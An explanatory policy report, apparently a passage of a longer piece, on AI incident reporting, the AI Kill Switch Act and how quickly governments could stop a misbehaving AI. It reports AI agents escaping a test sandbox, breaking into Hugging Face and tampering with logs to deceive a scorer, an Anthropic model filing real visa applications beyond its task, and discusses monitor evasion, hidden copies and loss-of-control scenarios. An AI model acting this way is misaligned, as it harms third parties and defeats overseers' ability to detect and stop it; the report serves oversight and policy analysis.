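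These deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident, and they apply only to events that meet the legal definition of one. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, which is longer than any of these deadlines. But most of California's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an agent that got into a health portal without hurting anyone would probably not qualify.

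A federal law might replace some of the state deadlines. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

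### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. (His administration calls AI "super intelligence".) The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials.

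Its first case came within days. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application.

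The Force responded that companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm, calling this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. However, the Force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). On 17 October, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering (MeriTalk, 2026). Companies had strong political reasons to report by then, but it is unclear what law would have punished one that didn't.

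The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a Defense Department under secretary, is building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He reported progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

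By then the Force was putting less emphasis on threats. In November its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, because fear of penalties might discourage reporting, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. But the Force was only advising agencies, and a company would have to find out which of them had agreed. Companies might also lose another protection, because a 2015 law that shields them when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

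A single reporting system would be useful partly because so many offices now have a role. Federal guidance asks companies to report AI incidents to two centers, one at the standards agency NIST and one at the National Security Agency, in addition to any report the law requires them to send to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Justice Department has set up its own AI task force to coordinate investigations and deal with the Super Intelligence Force (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). In the House, a new AI caucus intends to act as a "rapid-response body" that investigates the causes of incidents and informs Congress. Each of these offices may have a good use for the information, but until one of them is responsible for sharing it with the others, companies have to work out which to contact.

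### What companies should do before they call

The federal guidance, published on 16 October, lists ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) points out that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions would not be the main cause of a control incident. The guidance also covers near-misses.

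Several of the practices would shorten stages that no government office controls. Companies should plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has got somewhere it should not be, which could speed up detection. They should also decide in advance when to shut an agent down, including when its monitor fails or is tampered with. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should check the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms before restarting an agent, which could lengthen reversal, but for a good reason.

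The guidance is voluntary, so it is unclear how many companies follow it. In a separate accord with the White House, leading developers promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an independent committee, which will check compliance, to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

Stopping an agent can also be harder than switching off a computer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarizes the report of a workshop that NIST held in May 2026 with more than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society. Participants noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many tools and connected services, so staff may also have to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions. Afterwards they may be unable to reproduce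 what happened, because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions. The workshop collected expert opinion and did not measure how often these problems occur.

Customers who run AI agents seem poorly prepared too. Kiteworks, which sells security products, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The company has a commercial interest in that result.

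### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give American law the kind of emergency threshold that RAND's researchers had found missing. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their models, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it.

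The bill applies to an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers the system to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a model in the year of its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could presumably correct this.

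Any of four events would count as a "covered incident":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include removing its own safety restrictions and getting access to its own weights without permission.

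Officials could check the second against figures, but only after the harm has happened. The other three could happen before anyone is hurt, which makes them more useful in an emergency. But all three require someone to interpret what the system was doing. The fourth is also very broad, because an agent that books the wrong flight after misreading its instructions could count as pursuing a goal nobody intended.

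The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would decide whether a covered incident had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Neither could veto the order, but both might catch a false alarm, since the Commerce Department's testing center could examine the model and the intelligence director might know whether a foreign government was involved. The bill sets no deadline for the consultations and doesn't specify what happens if one of these officials can't be reached.

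An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from running or shut it down completely. Under the bill, the secretary would also consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify.

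The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, whereas courts have 24 hours to rule on takeovers of financial companies.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That may not deter the largest developers, because a company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day. But the government could also sue, and most companies would probably obey anyway, as Anthropic did in June without such a statute.

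Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. This deadline is the bill's weakest point if the aim is speed, because the secretary could order a shutdown within hours of hearing about an incident, but the company could lawfully wait two weeks before telling anyone.

### Whether the bill would have applied in 2026

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But, as Anadolu Agency pointed out, the bill generally covers behavior outside structured testing, and this attack began during a test. One of the models involved also had not been released.

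The bill would probably not have covered the other 2026 incidents described here. The agent in the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI model, and the visa applications came from an Anthropic model that was being tested. The Claude Fable 5 incident involved people getting around the safeguards rather than the model escaping control, and the model was three days old.

One reason to exclude tests is that developers deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it, and they might do so less if every result could lead to an order. But once an agent leaves the test environment and enters someone else's computer, the owner has the same problem whether or not the agent was being tested. The voluntary guidance covers such incidents but gives nobody the power to order a shutdown.

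Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, assessed the federal government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a powerful system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The bill is written mainly for the first. It would not help much against a foreign actor that had stolen a model's weights, because the secretary could order only the company to act, and it might apply to a biological weapon only after people had died.

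### Whether Congress will pass it

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. The rules requiring companies to be able to stop their models would be due 90 days after the bill became law.

Lieu will have more influence in the next Congress because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but that overriding a presidential veto would be difficult. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favor,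 at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin sees some signs of that much support for kill switches and mandatory incident reporting, but admits that the evidence is less clear than for other measures.

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. This would make a shutdown faster to carry out, but the company would decide when to do it, so officials would gain no new authority.

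Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

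### Powers outside the United States

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, which could speed up detection. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which suits a long dispute better than an emergency that unfolds within hours.

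Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption of energy, money or communications. An AI incident that threatened such damage would qualify, but ministers would have to show that existing laws were not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. If the AI model involved ran on servers in another country, ministers could restrict its use in Britain but might need that country's help to stop it.

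China revised its national emergency plan in 2025 and included AI security among the risks that officials should monitor. This may help them detect an emergency, but the plan is less clear about who could order a company to shut a model down.

### Objections to emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that emergency powers invite abuse and should have objective triggers and an expiry date. The AI Kill Switch Act partly meets the first condition, but its orders, like the one against Claude Fable 5, would have no expiry date. If the secretary ignored a company's request for reconsideration, the order would stand, so even an order made in good faith could still be in force months later. Adding an expiry date would not delay the initial order.

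Supporters of the bill can reply that the government already uses emergency powers against AI models, with fewer conditions than the bill would impose. The government issued its June order against Claude Fable 5 under export law and skipped interagency review. The bill would require two consultations, a proportionate measure and an answer within five days. Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models." This is a good argument for a statute, but the bill leaves the export powers in place, so an official could still avoid its conditions by sending a company a letter under export law.

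The Atlantic Council wants improvised orders to come with written findings and notice to Congress. The bill would require the secretary to report to Congress on each order and the determination behind it, but sets no deadline for the report. It would also exempt what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. That could make companies more willing to share embarrassing evidence, but journalists and researchers would be less able to check whether an order was justified.

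Paul questioned who would have to comply, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyzes prescriptions. The cost and revenue tests in Lieu's bill would exclude nearly all medical software. But if officials shut down a covered model, hospitals would still lose any software that ran on it.

The most practical objection to an AI kill switch may be the harm to businesses. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight and cause economic harm if officials act too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer more, because they can't afford to maintain several models. Both men work for security companies, but the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed that the risk is real.

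The bill's sponsors respond that officials would start with the mildest measure that works. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes slowing and suspending a model as alternatives to shutting it down. Moving customers to an earlier version would also reduce the harm, if that version did not have the same fault. Guccione advises customers to prepare by listing which model each of their important processes depends on and having a fallback ready.

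Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, raised a different doubt in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said there was no "magical kill switch", meaning that rival countries would keep advancing if the United States slowed down. That is an argument against pausing AI development in general, but it has little bearing on an order to stop one malfunctioning model, because every other American model would keep running.

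### One incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that helps run electricity networks and hospital supply rooms, and both the agent and the company meet the bill's thresholds. At one electricity company, the agent starts leaving some of its commands out of the log that a monitor reads. This is concealment, so it is a covered incident even though the power has not gone out. The hours in the table are invented, but the last column follows the bill.

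| Hour | Step | What the bill requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts to hide some of its commands | Nothing yet |
| 6 | The developer's staff notice gaps in the log | Nothing yet |
| 10 | They conclude that the agent is hiding its actions | A report within 15 days, by hour 370 |
| 12 | The developer phones CISA | Nothing this early |
| 12–18 | CISA's analysts examine the records | A finding that a covered incident has occurred |
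| 13–15 | **First consultation:** the secretary of commerce | Consultation, but not consent |
| 13–17 | **Second consultation:** the director of national intelligence | Consultation, but not consent |
| 18–20 | The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, makes the finding and signs an order | A proportionate measure |
| 20–22 | The developer stops the agent at electricity companies and moves hospitals to an earlier version | Compliance as soon as practicable |
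| By 68 | The developer asks the secretary to reconsider | A request within 48 hours of the order |
| By 188 | The secretary answers, or the request fails | An answer within five days of the request |
| By 1,460 | The developer goes to the appeals court | A petition within 60 days of the order |

The decision delay is 22 hours. The two consultations don't lengthen it, because both finish while the analysts are still working. If the secretary had waited for the analysts and then consulted the two officials one after the other, the measure would have taken effect at hour 28.

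The reporting deadline matters far more. If the developer had waited until the last permitted hour to call CISA and every later step had taken as long as before, the agent would have run until hour 380, almost 16 days after it began hiding its commands. The developer could also have stopped the agent at hour 10 without calling anyone, because the bill doesn't require a company to wait for an order.

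## How much time an AI emergency might leave governments

In the invented incident, the developer and the government took 22 hours to stop a misbehaving agent. Some researchers think an AI system that can improve itself could leave much less time, or give no recognizable warning. Nobody has built such a system, so the argument is partly speculative. But the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly existing agents can act and how long people can take to notice.

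### The argument from speed

The best-known discussion of how quickly an AI emergency could unfold is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition he called takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

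With later additions, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will become able to do the research that improves AI.
2. Each improvement will make them better at that research, so they could far exceed human ability within days or months.
3. People may not recognize the danger while they can still stop it.
4. Human institutions need more time than this to understand a new problem, agree on a response and carry it out.
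5. Once a system is far more capable than people, they cannot regain control of it.

If all five premises are true, governments can't rely on decisions they make during the emergency, and only earlier preparations will help. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defends the fourth, arguing that problems would arrive much faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

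A version of the fifth premise is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI. This claim doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, so evidence for a slow takeoff would not refute it.

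Bostrom described the pace with an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to his book, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort applied to improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power grows in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to ability, the two cancel out and ability grows linearly.

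A system that doubled its ability every month would go from 1 unit to 1,000 in about ten months, while one that gained 1 unit a month would need 83 years. These figures are only illustrative, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, but they show that the second premise depends on whether AI research gets harder as quickly as AI gets better at it.

### Which institutions could act in time

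| Warning | Who acted that fast in earlier cases | Who would probably be too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Air traffic managers, who cleared American skies in about two and a half hours, and nuclear commanders, who plan for minutes | Cabinets without a plan, boards and legislatures |
| Days | The Commerce Department with Claude Fable 5 (about a day), and bank regulators in 2023 (4 days from the start of the run) | Congress |
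| Weeks | Congress in 2008 (18 days to pass a law, 43 to the first payment), and Kennedy's government (36 days to a blockade) | Officials setting up a new agency or negotiating a treaty |
| Years | Legislatures creating standing powers, such as the 1991 exception that bank regulators used in 2023 | Nobody, if they start early |

A fast takeoff would leave time only for the institutions in the first row, and perhaps the second. In a moderate takeoff, Congress could act if its members agreed that there was an emergency.

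These times are optimistic because several of them start when officials received a warning. They leave out the wait for that warning, which was 83 days in the Medicare case. Even an office that can act within an hour of a phone call would be delayed by such a wait.

### How fast the agents acted in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. Agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report. Day 0 is the day of the first breach of Hugging Face.

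| Date (UTC) | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use the internet without permission | −46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff link it to a test but advise that the test need not stop | −14 |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing | −6 to −4 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | −3 |
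| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets another alert and starts stopping the tests five and a half hours later | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | 10 |
| By 23 July | President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has received a briefing | 12 at most |

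The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m. on Saturday 11 July. By 4:07 p.m. that day, they could run commands on one of its servers. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, people familiar with the attack said that a similar one would typically take even a talented hacker a couple of weeks.

An investigation by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). After one agent found a way to get data, hundreds were using the same method within hours.

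Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI took nine days from the first breach to connect the attack with its own agents, and it might easily have taken longer. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

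It is unclear exactly when the White House found out. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported on 23 July that Kratsios had been briefed, but did not give the date. A source told Business Standard that OpenAI had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. Even if OpenAI called on 20 July, a faster decision in Washington could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier.

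The attack supports the premise that people may miss the danger while they can still act. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble for weeks, and the company admits that with hindsight some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the test on 27 June might still not have been enough. When OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July, it resumed testing before the leaders of its incident response understood why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. The attack is not evidence of a fast takeoff, though, because the agents were not making themselves more intelligent.

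### Four replies, and their limits

One reply is that AI will improve gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is excellent at it. He therefore expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Governments would find it hard to miss the four-year doubling.

Bostrom expected a new human-level system to improve quickly by reading the internet or buying more hardware. Several readers in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that its developers would probably have used these advantages already to get it to that level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that scientific and engineering projects take longer than hours or days. Sandberg (2018) notes that physical machinery responds slowly, which would limit a system that needed to build or move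 things.

These arguments make a takeoff of minutes less likely, but a gradual one could still be too fast for many institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate that AI could go from human-level to vastly superhuman at AI research in less than a year. Governments would then have time to use their existing powers, but little time to design new ones. Individual incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can also happen fast even when AI progress is slow.

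Another reply is that governments and companies can prepare measures in advance and decide what will trigger them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit-breakers", similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too far. These suit accidents such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, because disconnecting the agents from each other stops the problem. A system deliberately resisting control would adapt, so for that case he proposes a planned series of increasingly severe measures, which officials would have to authorize.

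In June, OpenAI could have used a trigger, such as a rule that stopped any test when agents left their assigned environment. That rule would not have depended on the on-call staff's judgment. It would also have needed a condition for restarting, or testing might have resumed as it did on 7 July.

Triggers need thresholds that people accept and can measure. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Preparing the measures also takes a lot of work. In their pilot study, they judged that in the vast majority of cases a government could not use a measure in time unless it had prepared it beforehand. They rated only 13 of 65 measures, each at most twice, and put little weight on the results.

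A more serious problem is that a capable system may hide the signs that a trigger depends on. If a monitor has a one-in-five chance of detecting each dangerous action, it has a 99 percent chance of detecting at least one of twenty. If the system learns to avoid nine-tenths of those detections, the chance of detecting at least one falls to 33 percent.

The agents in July tampered with the logs of their actions, according to Forlini. They were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not OpenAI's security staff, and a separate monitoring tool still raised alerts. A trigger is therefore more reliable if it uses records that the system cannot change, though a more capable system might find a way around those too.

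Officials could also use AI to assess evidence faster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its public products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the attacking agents' dangerous actions. The reviewer had not been running during the test. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged.

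Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. Governments could avoid this delay by testing a suitable model beforehand. They would also need to know that the model did not share the faults of the system under investigation, because a model with the same faults might miss the same signs. Faster analysis might not have helped on 27 June, when staff correctly linked the activity to a test but still saw no need to stop it.

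The last reply is that developers can slow down. In Bostrom's equation, halving the effort at each level of ability doubles the time needed to pass through that level, so the system that needed ten months to go from 1 to 1,000 would need twenty. Developers could limit the slowdown to the stages they consider dangerous, or pause when a test finds something they don't understand.

After the attack, OpenAI introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026), and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It also plans to set thresholds for misbehavior during training, which will determine whether staff contain a model immediately, correct it while training continues, or wait until the next run.

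Slowing a whole industry is harder. Mengesha and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail under commercial pressure unless somebody verifies and enforces it. Scott Kupor's objection that rival countries would keep advancing also applies, so a lasting slowdown would probably need an agreement between governments, which could take years. Pacing would have to begin well before an emergency, because it can't slow a system that is already out of its developer's control. Governments would also have to use the extra time, which Britain largely failed to do in February 2020.

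### Delays particular to AI

In an AI incident, the developer holds most of the evidence, whereas in a flood or an epidemic officials can usually send their own people to look. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing. The full technical report came out on 26 August.

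Early explanations can also be wrong. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded a month later that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, was closer to its first explanation. Officials could order a shutdown before settling why the agents broke in, but the reason would matter when they decided whether the model was safe to restart.

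Preparation can shorten this delay considerably. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 agent transcripts only because OpenAI chose to share them. A law could instead require developers to preserve their agents' records and give named officials access within hours. Governments could also clear outside experts in advance. Analysts would still need time to read the records, and some of that delay can't be removed. The White House's framework for overseeing powerful models did not include a process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

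**Attribution**, or working out whose system is responsible, took five days, measured from Hugging Face's disclosure of the breach to OpenAI's announcement that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing whose system it was, but a government can't order a developer to stop its agents until it knows which developer is responsible.

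On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, though OpenAI's report does not give the date of that finding. If the companies had compared records on the 17th, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

A standing arrangement could let the victim of an attack by AI agents send identifying details to every large developer, each of which would search its own logs. This would save less time if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private computers, because no developer would have the logs and investigators would have to trace the attack in the usual way.

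**Ambiguous signs** are harder to prepare for. OpenAI had told its models to hack, so staff could easily mistake an escape for part of the test. The company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and only later understood that it resulted from models using forbidden methods to solve hard tasks, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI now plans to define which behavior staff must escalate and who can stop a test. This should shorten the delay for familiar signs, but the delay for unfamiliar ones is structural because someone has to interpret them when they appear.

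**Copies of a model** can keep an incident going after officials have stopped the original, and they can be hard to find even within one company. OpenAI believed that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but it found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. If an uncontrolled system were copying itself, the number of copies would multiply with each day of delay, as infections do in an epidemic.

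Copies in other countries add a legal delay because one government can't order a shutdown on another's territory. Governments could agree beforehand whom to contact and what evidence they will accept, and cloud companies could promise to check quickly for a particular model. These steps would remove much of the delay in notification. Each government would probably still want to decide for itself whether to shut down computers that its own citizens used, so some of the delay in getting its consent can't be removed. Gruetzemacher also warns that a system might leave dormant copies and return when officials relax their measures, so officials might have to continue a shutdown until they had searched for those copies.

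Finally, officials may hesitate because **essential services depend on the model**. Switching off an agent that helps run hospitals or power networks could hurt people immediately, while the harm from leaving it on might still be uncertain. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know its effects will be manageable. The fallbacks that Guccione recommended to businesses can therefore speed up authorization as well as limit the damage, especially if staff have practiced working without the model. If businesses also shared their lists of which services use each model, officials would not have to compile one during the emergency. Some services may have no safe substitute, so officials would need time to decide whether leaving the model on was more dangerous than switching it off.
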